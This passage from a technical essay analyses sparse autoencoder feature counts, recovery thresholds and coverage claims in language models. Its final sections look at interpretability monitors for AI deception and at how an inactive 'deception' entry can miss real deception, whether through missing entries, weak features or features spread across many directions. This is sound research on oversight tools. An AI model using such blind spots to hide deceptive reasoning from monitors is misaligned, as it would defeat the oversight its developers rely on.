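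This is the best available evidence about k in a language model, because nobody chose the answer in advance. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, however, the overlap is nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves recommend the method more for ruling out bad values than for finding an exact one. At an L0 of 750, some entries seemed cleaner than at 200 while others were worse, so there may be no single value that suits every entry. The method also assumes that the true directions overlap as little as possible. Toy networks sometimes give related features similar directions, as an earlier section described, and in that case the dictionary with the least overlap would not be the true one.

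The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 entries for the 50 features of their toy model, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Likewise, the figure of 200 includes only the features that fit into a dictionary of 32,768 entries. If a layer has many more features than that, the full k is higher.

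The starting L0 also mattered in the toy model. An SAE whose L0 started too high and gradually decreased to the correct value still learned the correct features, but one whose L0 started too low kept many of its mixed directions even after reaching that value. Raising the L0 of an SAE that was trained with too low a value may therefore not fix it.

### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer uses over a whole dataset, which is closer to n than to k. They take each SAE entry's share pᵢ of the total activation, summed over all inputs, and calculate

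F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. If 1,000 entries have equal shares, F is 1,000. If one entry has half of the total and the other 999 divide the rest equally, F is about 63.

In one layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 SAE entries were active at least some of the time, but the effective number was 5,600. The paper also gives a figure of 10,000 for what appears to be the same layer, so the estimate is uncertain by about a factor of two. Even 5,600 is more than ten times the model's 512 dimensions.

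Bereska and colleagues interpret F, the effective count, as the number of neurons the layer would need to represent its features without interference. F seems too low for that, because a feature that is active on one token in a million adds almost nothing to F but still needs its own direction if a decoder is to recover it. F is therefore likely to underestimate n.

F also inherits the circularity of the SAE it is computed from. In toy models with known features, F had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. In another small network, F stopped growing with dictionary size when the ℓ1 penalty was strong enough, but kept growing when the penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing layers under identical settings rather than relying on the absolute numbers. A large F does not establish superposition by itself, because an SAE trained on Gaussian noise would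 probably use all its dictionary entries about equally, making F close to the dictionary size.

### Defensible ranges

For a middle layer of a model with one to three billion parameters, **a defensible range for k is about 100 to 750**, with 200 to 300 most likely. The lower end allows for error in the overlap method, and the upper end is where that method gave mixed results. These figures apply to typical tokens and to features strong enough for an SAE to detect.

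These estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, because the dictionary is limited in size and the encoder's cut-off excludes faint features, which could number in the thousands. An SAE may also overcount by using several entries for one feature, for example to cover a circle or to rebuild the dominant direction that massive activations create. Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 entries rebuilding that direction in each dictionary, only about 1% of living entries. There is no comparable estimate for larger models, but the embeddings that Deng and colleagues studied suggest that k rises with width, though less than proportionally.

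The evidence on n is much weaker. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. Two training runs of an SAE can be compared in a similar way, and Delisle and Tan found that 44% to 68% of entries in one run had a close match in another. Suppose the figure is 50% for a dictionary with 65,536 entries. If the unmatched entries are training artefacts, the dictionary contains about 33,000 real features. If every entry is real and each run finds a random half of the features, there are about 131,000. Both estimates grow with the dictionary, so they still depend on the size the trainer chose.

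For a layer with about 4,000 dimensions, **the number of features n could plausibly be anywhere from 30,000 to tens of millions**. The low end comes from assuming that half the entries in a dictionary like Qwen-Scope's are artefacts, and the high end is the size of the largest dictionaries trained so far. Estimates from small dictionaries are probably too low because SAEs tend to miss rare features, although splitting one feature into several entries raises them. The running example's million features fall within this range, but no particular evidence supports that number. The ℓ1 threshold depends only logarithmically on n, so the uncertainty about k matters more.

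The estimates of n and k also have to cover the same set of features. Counting rarer features raises n a great deal and k somewhat. An L0 of 200 from a dictionary of 32,768 entries is therefore a lower limit on k for a layer with a million features, rather than an estimate of it, provided that most of the active entries correspond to separate features.

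## Whether language model layers lie inside the recoverable region

An SAE's learned dictionary has a known width, number of entries and L0, so we can compare it directly with the thresholds. The model's own features are harder to compare because nobody knows how many there are, how many are active or what their directions are. A layer's learned dictionary could therefore lie inside the recoverable region even if the model's own features do not.

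### Three released dictionaries

The table uses one dictionary that the Qwen Team trained for Qwen3-8B and two that EleutherAI trained for much smaller models. The sizes come from Borobia and colleagues. The ceilings on k assume random directions and no noise, and "clean" again means about one error per five inputs.

| | Qwen3-8B | Pythia-160m | SmolLM2-135M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width d | 4,096 | 768 | 576 |
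| Dictionary entries n | 65,536 | 65,536 | 36,864 |
| L0 | 50 or 100 | 64 | 64 |
| One-step readout, almost every code, clean | about 70 | about 15 | about 12 |
| ℓ1 minimisation, every code | at most 340 | at most 36 | at most 30 |
| ℓ1 minimisation, almost every code | about 670 | about 85 | about 67 |

The ℓ1 formula assigns 1 + t² dimensions to each active feature and a single total to all the inactive ones. For Qwen3-8B, the best t is about 1.94, so each active feature takes 4.75 dimensions and the inactive ones take about 900 in total. This leaves room for (4,096 − 900)/4.75, or about 670 active features. For a width of 2,304, as in Gemma-2-2B, and 65,536 entries, the best t is about 2.17 and the same calculation gives (2,304 − 458)/5.69, or about 325 active features.

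For the one-step readout, interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d). With 70 active features in the Qwen3-8B dictionary, this is 0.13, and the best cut-off is 0.62. At that cut-off, the readout makes about 0.08 false positives and 0.12 misses per input, or about one error per five inputs.

The Qwen3-8B dictionary is well inside the ℓ1 region. At the larger L0 setting of 100, its codes would need nearly seven times as many active entries to fall outside it. Even a one-step readout would be error-free at an L0 of 50, and it would make about two errors per input at 100.

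The two small models, by contrast, have an L0 four to five times the one-step ceiling. A TopK encoder that used the right directions and kept 64 entries would get about 35 of them right for Pythia-160m and about 29 for SmolLM2-135M. ℓ1 minimisation would do much better, but SmolLM2's 64 active entries are so close to the ceiling of 67 that it might still fail on up to a quarter of codes. Enforcing non-negative values would help by raising the three ceilings to about 830, 98 and 79.

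Noise widens the gap between the models. By the LASSO formula for features of either sign, the squared error in the code can reach 23 times the squared length of the noise for SmolLM2 and about 4 times for Pythia, but it stays below 0.3 times for Qwen3-8B with 100 active entries. SAEs leave much of the activation unexplained, so being just inside the noiseless limit is of little practical use.

The one-step figures rest on treating interference as normally distributed. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a bound that does not need this approximation. For random directions and any set of active features chosen independently of them, reading on/off features with a cut-off of 1/2 succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

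d ≥ 8k ln(2n/δ)

At an 80% success rate, this guarantees 38 active features for Qwen3-8B, 7 for Pythia-160m and 5 for SmolLM2-135M. The normal approximation with the same cut-off gives about 50 for Qwen3-8B. In the running example, the theorem guarantees about 30 active features at a 90% success rate. The width grows linearly with k here, whereas Garg and colleagues proved nearly quadratic growth for readouts that must work on every input.

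Vompa also ran 40,000 trials for each of many combinations of k, d and n, with up to 24 active features and 4,096 features in total. The normal approximation matched the observed failure rate more closely as failures became rarer, and a clean reading requires failures to be rare.

None of this is evidence about the models yet, because the SAEs that EleutherAI trained on a randomly initialised copy of SmolLM2-135M have the same ceilings and L0 as the SAEs for the trained model.

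### How the answer depends on n and k

If a layer has more features than the dictionary has entries, the ceiling is lower. The next table gives the ℓ1 ceiling for almost every code at two widths.

| Features n | Ceiling at width 2,304 | Ceiling at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | about 390 | about 840 |
| 65,536 | about 325 | about 670 |
| 1 million | about 190 | about 370 |
| 10 million | about 140 | about 270 |
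| 1 billion | about 90 | about 170 |

At a width of 4,096, raising the feature count n from a million to a billion lowers the ceiling on the number of active features k only from about 370 to about 170. A tenfold error in n matters about as much as a 40% error in k. Accurate estimates of k therefore matter more, although the range of plausible n is so wide that it can still change whether a layer lies inside the recoverable region.

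Whether a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B lies inside the region depends on its feature count and its k. The overlap method in the previous section put k at 200 to 300, using dictionaries of 32,768 entries. The ceiling on k for that many features is about 390, so ℓ1 minimisation should work. If the layer really has a million features, the ceiling falls to about 190, while k can only rise, because it now counts features that the smaller dictionary had no room for, so the layer would be outside the region. It would also be outside at an L0 of 750, the top of the defensible range, for every feature count in the table.

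No comparable estimate of k exists for a layer of width 4,096. If k grew in proportion to width, the estimate of 200 to 300 would become about 360 to 530. The evidence from embeddings suggests slower growth, so a range of 200 to 530 seems reasonable. That whole range is below the ceiling for 65,536 features. With a million features, the ceiling is 370, which is in the middle of the range.

The figures in the table are for features of broadly similar strength. If most of the active features are weak, a decoder can still find the strong ones when more features are active than the ceiling allows, as the section on noise showed.

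### Leverage

The ceilings assume random directions, and released dictionaries can be checked against that assumption. Borobia and colleagues did so with a quantity called *leverage*, which measures how much a feature's direction adds to what the other directions already cover. For feature i it is

gᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

Leverage lies between 0 and 1. A feature with a leverage of 1 has a dimension to itself, meaning no combination of the other features' directions can reproduce its direction. If the leverage is near 0, the other directions can reproduce it with small coefficients, whose squares sum to gᵢ/(1 − gᵢ). The n leverages sum to d, so their average is d/n, which is 1/16 in the Qwen3-8B dictionary.

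Low leverage makes a feature hard to read linearly. If the best linear probe for feature i is scaled so that its response to feature i is 1, the squares of its responses to all other features add up to 1/gᵢ − 1. The three directions in the plane each have a leverage of 2/3, so this sum is 1/2, because each probe responds to each of the other two features with −1/2. At a leverage of 1/16 the sum is 15, and at 1/32 it is 31, so halving a small leverage roughly doubles the variance of the feature's interference.

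Average interference is lowest when every feature has the same leverage. Random dictionaries come very close to this minimum. The seven that Borobia and colleagues generated, with the same shapes as the released dictionaries, were at most 0.05% above it. In a dictionary far above the minimum, leverage is uneven, and some features are harder to read than they would be in a random dictionary.

### When every linear probe must fail

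To find when a particular feature becomes unreadable, which average interference does not show, Borobia and colleagues use the exact worst-case limit from the section on linear probes. They call it the feature's *collision frontier*. Suppose the feature's direction is a combination of the others, wᵢ = Σ zⱼwⱼ, with no coefficient larger than 1 in absolute value. Moving the terms with negative coefficients to the left-hand side makes the left an average of activations in which feature i is on, and the right an average of activations in which it is off. The two averages are equal, so no linear probe with a cut-off can separate the activations with the feature on from those with it off.

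The number of active features required is 1 plus the total size of the negative coefficients for the left-hand side, and the total of the positive coefficients for the right-hand side. The frontier κᵢ is the larger of these two numbers, minimized over all such combinations. Some probe with a cut-off reads on/off feature i correctly on every input with k active features if and only if κᵢ is above k.

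In the plane, w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, so w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0. This equation has three active features on one side and none on the other, so the frontier is 3. Probes therefore work with up to two active features, which matches the result in the section on linear probes.

Borobia and colleagues calculated κᵢ exactly for every feature of their small networks but not for released dictionaries, where each linear programme would have over 100,000 variables for a dictionary of 65,536 entries. They used a bound instead. If a feature's leverage is at most 1/2, the others can reproduce its direction with coefficients whose squares add up to gᵢ/(1 − gᵢ). The sum of their absolute values is then at most √(n − 1) times the square root of that, so

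κᵢ ≤ 1 + √((n − 1)gᵢ/(1 − gᵢ))

Once k reaches the right-hand side, every linear probe for that feature must fail on some input.

### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues applied the bound to 24 SAE dictionaries for Qwen models, Pythia-160m and SmolLM2-135M. They also applied it to 16 MLP output matrices from a small hybrid model, LFM2.5-350M. Each column of these output matrices is the direction in which one neuron writes to the residual stream. They scaled every column to length one and compared each matrix with a random one of the same shape.

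All 40 released matrices had more average interference than their random counterparts, by 0.6% to 20% of the minimum. They reached guaranteed failure for some feature at between 13 and 45 active features, which was 4 to 40 fewer than for their random counterparts.

The excess depended more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B, it was 8% in layer 4, 20% in layer 17 and 2% in layer 30. In one layer of Pythia-160m, it stayed near 7% as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,536 entries.

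In the SmolLM2 pair from the previous section, the excess was larger for the trained model in all ten layers. This is evidence against the explanation that SAE training produces uneven leverage on any data. Borobia and colleagues know of no other pair of this kind.

They conclude that the excess reflects what the model learned. That seems right, but the excess need not come from relationships between individual features. If a dictionary's directions favour some parts of the space over others, scaling them to length one can make leverage uneven even when they are otherwise random. None of the controls reproduces the trained dictionary's covariance, so the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from one that depends on a more specific arrangement of features.

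The comparison in active features is also weaker than it appears, because the leverage bound can prove failure but not safety. It therefore doesn't support Borobia and colleagues' description of the random dictionary as still safe at sparsities where the released one has already failed. For the random dictionaries of 800 features in 400 dimensions, the bound is about 29, but the actual limit was about 8.9. The difference of 4 to 40 levels is between two upper limits, so the true limits could be much closer together.

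The frontier has three further limitations. It describes the worst input, however rare. It covers only linear probes with a cut-off, so a feature beyond its frontier may still be recoverable by ℓ1 minimisation. It also counts dead entries in full, even though they never affect a reconstruction, because their directions change the leverage of all the other entries. This last limitation matters less for the Qwen dictionaries, in which almost no entries are dead.

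The toy networks trained to minimise the fourth power of their errors had a limit 42% higher than random dictionaries at width 50, but only 18% higher at width 400. Training only the readout on a fixed random dictionary gave no such improvement, so the gain came from the trained dictionary's directions.

### What uneven leverage does to typical inputs

An excess of 20% is a modest problem for a one-step readout on typical inputs. It raises the average interference variance as much as narrowing the layer from 4,096 to about 3,400 dimensions would, and it lowers the one-step ceiling for Qwen3-8B from about 70 to about 58.

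Features with the lowest leverage are harder to recover than the average feature. For a random dictionary of the Qwen3-8B shape, the leverage bound guarantees failure at about 67 active features. For the three released dictionaries, it guarantees failure at 45 or fewer, and at no fewer than 27 if the largest gap from the random dictionary is 40. The bound then puts the lowest leverage in each released dictionary between about 0.009 and 0.029, compared with an average of 0.0625. At an L0 of 50, if entries are active independently and equally often, interference has a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.28 for the lowest-leverage feature and 0.11 for an average one.

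At the lower end, a probe would still work on most inputs. At the upper end, a probe using the cut-off that suits the average feature would flag the feature on about 2% of inputs, although it is present on fewer than 0.1%. So a dictionary that looks fine on average may contain a few features that no single probe can practically read.

We can infer little about ℓ1 minimisation from leverage. When one feature is active alone, ℓ1 minimisation returns the wrong code only if other directions can reproduce it with coefficients whose absolute values sum to less than 1. In the Qwen3-8B dictionaries, the leverage bound shows only that this sum is at most 44 for the worst feature. The uneven leverage shows that these dictionaries differ from the Gaussian ones the ℓ1 curve is based on, but not whether the difference moves the curve.

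A general theorem cannot settle the question either. Levine gives a version of the restricted isometry guarantee with the best possible constant, due to Cai and Zhang, which requires δ at order 2k to be below 1/√2 instead of 0.41. Even this version does not apply if any two directions are less than 45 degrees apart.

### Planting known codes

A direct test would take a released dictionary, pick k entries at random, add up their directions and check whether ℓ1 minimisation returns the same entries. Repeating this for increasing k would measure the dictionary's own threshold without assuming that its directions are random. No test of this kind appears to have been published for an SAE trained on a language model. It would need little compute, since each round of approximate message passing on the Qwen3-8B dictionary takes about half a billion multiplications.

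Several experiments come close to testing whether language model layers lie inside the recoverable region. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* froze trained dictionaries of 4,096 entries in 512 dimensions and compared the trained encoder with three iterative decoders that look for a code with a fixed number of active entries. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one entry at a time and refits all the values after each step, worked better on real activations than the other two, which revise many entries at once. The paper attributes this to activations not being exactly sparse in the learned dictionary. But the true codes were unknown, so the experiment could only measure how well each method reconstructed the activations.

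*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) planted known sparse codes in a dictionary that was not learned from a language model. It trained the dictionary and a TopK encoder together to pass the codes through a narrow layer, then used the recovered codes to predict the activations of a second network that had compressed the same features differently. The predictions stayed almost perfect until the width fell below roughly k ln(n/k).

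That result is much better than the one-step ceilings above would suggest, but the two are hard to compare. A few wrong or missing entries count as errors in support recovery but barely affect the accuracy of such predictions. Liu and colleagues also trained the dictionary specifically so that a one-step encoder could read it, which is not an objective of language model training.

Vompa tested iterative encoders on real activations, using SAEs with four times as many entries as dimensions and an L0 of 32. For the image model CLIP ViT-Base, which has a width of 768, the one-step ceiling for an SAE of this size is about 18. This is below the L0, so further iterations should help, and they reduced the unexplained variance from 30% to 24%. For Qwen3-4B, which has a width of 2,560, the ceiling is about 50. This is above the L0, so iterations should make little difference. An encoder that repeatedly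 corrected all its estimates was no better than a standard one, and with 16 iterations it was worse.

Matching pursuit, which subtracts one feature at a time, does not fit this pattern. On Qwen3-4B, it cut the increase in prediction loss caused by the SAE from 0.100 to 0.041. Vompa argues that removing the strongest features first helps because a language model's active features differ greatly in strength. The one-step ceilings assume equal strengths, which may make them too optimistic for language models. But each encoder was trained with its own dictionary, so better feature directions could also explain the gain.

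### The model's own features

For the fitted dictionaries, the answer depends mostly on model size. At the released L0 settings, ℓ1 minimisation should recover almost every code in the Qwen3-8B dictionary if that dictionary's threshold is anywhere near that of a random one. For the two small models, it has little or no margin. It would fail to recover *every* code for either of them even with random directions, because an L0 of 64 exceeds the upper limits of 36 and 30. For Qwen3-8B, the upper limit of 340 is too loose to show whether recovering every code is possible, and closely related dictionary entries may rule it out anyway.

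For the model's own features, the choice of decoder makes the largest difference. **A one-step readout is probably outside its clean region in every language model layer with an estimate of k.** At a width of 2,304 with 32,768 features, a clean reading needs k to be about 40 or less, but even the low end of the defensible range for k is 100. With 200 active features, a TopK encoder with the correct directions would get about 140 of its 200 entries right. This conclusion is fairly robust because a larger n, a larger k, uneven leverage and noise would all make the readout worse.

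The evidence does not settle whether language model layers lie inside the recoverable region for ℓ1 minimisation on typical inputs. Layers of 2,000 to 4,000 dimensions are inside the region if they have tens of thousands of features and a few hundred active at once. With millions of features, the narrower layers are probably outside, and the wider ones could be inside or outside.

Even when a layer lies inside the region, its features can be recovered only if their directions are known. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) illustrates this with synthetic codes that a network had learned to compress. Sparse inference recovered the features almost perfectly at every sparsity tested when it was given the true codes to learn from. When it had to find the dictionary from activations alone, the average correlation with the true features was about 0.86 with one active feature and dropped noticeably as more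 became active.

Levine says it is an open problem when an SAE's objective recovers the true directions of features that occur together and when it merges them. A favourable position on the ℓ1 curve shows that a layer's activations could determine its features' values given the right dictionary, but until someone solves this problem, it gives no reason to think that a particular SAE has found that dictionary.

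## What the thresholds imply for coverage claims

Suppose a developer runs an SAE on a model's activations and concludes that the active entries are all the features the model had active. The theory of sparse recovery can support that conclusion, but only through an argument with four premises:

1. The layer's activations are sparse sums of feature directions.
2. The number of active features k is below the threshold of the decoder.
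3. The learned dictionary contains the true directions.
4. The decoder performs as well in practice as its threshold assumes.

If all four premises are true, the list of active features is complete, except for features too weak to stand out from the noise. But each premise is a factual claim about one layer and one dictionary, which theorems about random matrices can't establish.

According to the previous section, k is probably too high for an ordinary SAE encoder and may or may not be low enough for ℓ1 minimisation. The second premise of a claim that an encoder's list of features is complete is therefore probably false. The developer could switch to per-input sparse coding, or claim only that the list contains most of the strong features. Either way, the claim still needs the other premises.

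### Error that remains as dictionaries grow

If activations were sparse sums of directions, a large enough dictionary with enough active entries should reconstruct them almost exactly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined how far SAEs fall short of this. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they kept L0 near 60 and modelled the unexplained share of variance as a constant plus a term that shrinks as the dictionary grows. Shi and colleagues give the fitted formula for a dictionary with m entries as

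0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

This comes to 31% for a dictionary of 16,384 entries, 22% for a million and 20% for 16 million. The constant of 18.6% would remain however large the dictionary became, but that is an extrapolation beyond the measured sizes.

Small and large SAEs had high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens. A linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, so Engels and colleagues think it includes features that the SAE has not yet learned. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers they studied.

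The constant part of the error could mean that activations contain something dense, which would contradict the premise that they are sparse sums. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues that Shi and colleagues describe, doubling the dictionary lowered the error, excluding a constant term, by about 16% on GPT-2 activations but only about 3% on Gaussian noise. A noise-like component in real activations would therefore leave an error that hardly shrinks as the dictionary grows.

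A less troubling explanation is that the SAEs had too few active entries. An SAE with an L0 of 60 cannot represent 200 active features, however large its dictionary is. The overlap method described earlier estimated k at 200 or more in a layer of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Engels and colleagues also found that the unpredictable part of the error shrank when L0 was higher. The persistent error therefore doesn't refute sparsity. Increasing L0 and dictionary size together would show whether the constant falls towards zero.

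Some of the error comes from massive activations. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. This reduced the error outside that direction by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested.

The model's predictions depend on the error, whatever it consists of. When Engels and colleagues intervened on the two parts of the error, intervening on each part raised the model's prediction loss in proportion to that part's size. Shi and colleagues report a similar finding by Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who replaced parts of an 18-layer model with sparse dictionaries that imitate what those parts compute. About 39% of the weighted influence from input to output still ran through reconstruction errors.

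### Why variance explained is not a share of features

An SAE that explains 80% of the variance has not necessarily found 80% of the features. A feature's contribution to the variance grows with its frequency and with the square of its strength, so a few strong, common features can account for nearly all of it. The table gives three examples for the case where feature directions barely overlap and the dictionary perfectly reproduces the features it contains.

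| Features in the layer | Features in the dictionary | Variance explained | Share of features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of strength 1 and 2,000 of strength 0.1, equally common | the strong ones | 83% | 5% |
| 100 of strength 1 and 2,000 of strength 0.05, equally common | the strong ones | 95% | 5% |
| 10,000 active on 1% of tokens and 990,000 active on one token in a million, equally strong | the common ones | 99% | 1% |

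Features that carry little variance can still have large effects. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who split concept vectors into a part to which the model's output is especially sensitive and a remainder. The sensitive part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with another concept's sensitive part put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was replaced. These experiments used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication.

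### Planted features

Researchers can test the premise that the dictionary contains the true directions by generating the data themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 entries and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the true values. They counted a feature as recovered if some entry had a cosine of at least 0.8 with its direction.

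When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200. The TopK SAE found 99.9%, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its stricter limit on active entries.

The reconstruction score was not strong evidence in this setting. By the counting argument applied earlier to GPT-2, such an SAE could explain at most about 97% of the variance in Gaussian noise, because there are so many ways to choose 20 entries out of 3,200 to fit only 100 coordinates.

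The task is also harder than the ratio of 32 features per dimension suggests. By the ℓ1 formula, a decoder can recover about 14 active features when there are 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, or 16 if it enforces non-negative values. Inputs average 20 active features, so most have too many to recover even for a decoder that knows the true directions. If the features were equally strong, a one-step encoder that used the true directions and kept 20 entries would get only about 7 right. The TopK SAE nevertheless learned nearly all the directions. **A dictionary can therefore be right when its codes are mostly wrong**, so a test of one does not show whether the other is right.

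In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages can make coverage look better or worse than it is. The most common 8% of features account for 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. If the recovered features are exactly the most common ones, the TopK SAE would have the right direction for nearly everything active on a typical input, while lacking more than half of the features. That might be enough for summarizing typical inputs, but it is not enough for finding one rare and dangerous feature.

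Other planted tests show how much recovery depends on the settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a TopK SAE recovered 98% of 128 features at an L0 of 20 and 23% at an L0 of 50. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) varied the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size and how often one feature occurred only alongside another. No run recovered the whole dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine between a true feature and its best match was 0.5 to 0.7, and the learned codes had about ten times too many active entries.

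### Random dictionaries on real activations

The true features of a language model are unknown, so developers rely on indirect measures of whether an SAE's entries are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures by training three versions of SAEs. The first kept the dictionary fixed at random values, and the second did the same with the encoder. The third let dictionary entries move during training but required them to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

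The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single entry identifies a concept such as a profession or a language, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing entries alters one fact about a subject and leaves others intact.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
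| Dictionary kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated descriptions were no better for distinguishing the SAEs. A language model wrote a description of each entry, and a second model used the description to predict where the entry would be active. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% of the time for the one kept near its random start.

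Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In 30 comparisons, the trained SAE was significantly better at explaining variance every time, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Only layer 12 is informative for causal editing, as Shi and colleagues note, because every SAE scored near 0.5 at the other two layers tested.

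The baseline kept near its random start is also less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 with that start leaves each entry a free component of length 0.6, which training can point in any direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within the range of any entry. But an entry can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature, which may be enough to detect many features, by the rough calculation in the section on unknown directions.

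The completely random dictionary is a cleaner control, and its probing score is the most worrying result, at almost nine tenths of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. With 73,728 random directions, some will correlate with almost any common concept. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own directions, though it isn't evidence that the dictionary is wrong. Learned directions do better on other tests. In one by Makelov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, a random dictionary was much worse at controlling how GPT-2 identifies which person a sentence refers to.

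Even the entries that seem most important may be products of a particular training run. In five models with massive activations, Delisle and Tan ranked entries by how much removing them harmed the model's predictions. An average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. Training without the dominant direction raised the share of top entries with a match to 73% to 99.5%. A developer who inspects only the most important entries should check whether they recur across runs.

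### Known concepts without an entry

A more direct test of coverage is to list concepts that the model knows and look for each one in the dictionary. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but their dictionary of 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them. Engels and colleagues recount that, in the same study, a concept's frequency in text largely predicted whether a dictionary had learned it. According to Shi and colleagues, the researchers expected that they were orders of magnitude short of a full inventory of features.

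The missing boroughs might not have directions of their own. A model could store a borough as a combination of features for London, local government and a particular name, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no entry for that borough. The test shows that the dictionary lacks a concept people would expect, but that concept may not be one of the model's features.

Board games avoid part of this problem because researchers can use a probe to check whether a property is present. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues on a model trained to predict chess moves. Linear probes identified properties of the board with a score of 0.98 out of 1. The best single dictionary entries averaged 0.48, although groups of entries could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85. The dictionary therefore captured much of the information, but often without a separate entry for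 each property.

Complex behaviours may be harder still to match with single entries. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for entries that represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 entries that best separated worked solutions from ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of these entries became more active on ordinary text when it included a few of the words that activated them most strongly. For 248 of the others, the researchers used a language model to search for ordinary text that activated the entry and paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

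That standard is strict because the search had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. It might find as many for entries that represent simpler concepts, so running it on such entries would show how informative the result of zero is. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning could be spread over many features.

The sparsity thresholds give a mathematical reason why a sparse decoder would miss a representation spread across many weak directions. Suppose that reasoning activates one strong cue, such as the word "wait", along with many weak perpendicular directions whose combined squared length is 1. Even with a perfect dictionary, ℓ1 decoding that reduces every estimate by 0.1 would keep the cue but only about 15% of that squared length if there are 100 weak directions, and about 0.02% if there are 1,000.

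### "No deception feature was active"

Gaps in coverage matter most when someone draws a conclusion from an inactive entry. If an entry for deception is active during a suspicious action, that is some evidence of deception even if the dictionary is badly incomplete. But if no such entry is active, we can infer honesty only if the dictionary contains every relevant feature and the encoder detects them.

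Developers already use SAEs to look for concerning features. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with interpretability methods", including SAE features, "as practical tools". Anthropic thus described the methods as useful but didn't claim there that they find every feature. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the company trained an SAE on one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Finding none of them active would be weak evidence about features that appear only in other layers.

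Finding no active entry for deception is only weak evidence that a transcript is honest. Suppose 10% of transcripts involve deception and there is a 60% chance that the dictionary has an entry for it (the figure for London boroughs). If such an entry is active in 80% of deceptive transcripts and no honest ones, finding no activity lowers the probability of deception from 10% to 5.5%. Reading more of the transcript might raise the 80% to 100%, but the probability would still be 4.3%, because the dictionary may not have an entry for deception at all.

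An existing entry can also be inactive when its feature is present. The survey by Shi and colleagues describes an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which an SAE entry for words that begin with S stayed inactive on the word "short". Another entry, specific to that word, carried the information about its first letter. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn against treating an inactive entry as evidence that information is absent. Shi and colleagues also describe a toy experiment by Bal in which 22 features had a close match in the dictionary. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of these features had a matching entry that was never active when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, as many as 17 did.

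A readout can also miss weak features. In the running example, a one-step readout with the cut-off of 0.72 detects a feature of strength 1 about 96% of the time, but one of strength 0.5 only 8% of the time. If the weaker feature stayed active for 20 tokens and interference varied independently from token to token, the readout would have about an 81% chance of detecting it at least once. Reading more text therefore helps with weak features, but not with missing entries.

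A developer who cares about one concept, such as deception, can train a probe on labelled examples and measure how often it misses deception in new situations, without needing a complete dictionary. The claim that a detector with a known miss rate found nothing would be narrower, but much easier to defend. However, examples written to train and test the probe may differ from deception that a model engages in by itself.

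### Features that only a slow decoder can read

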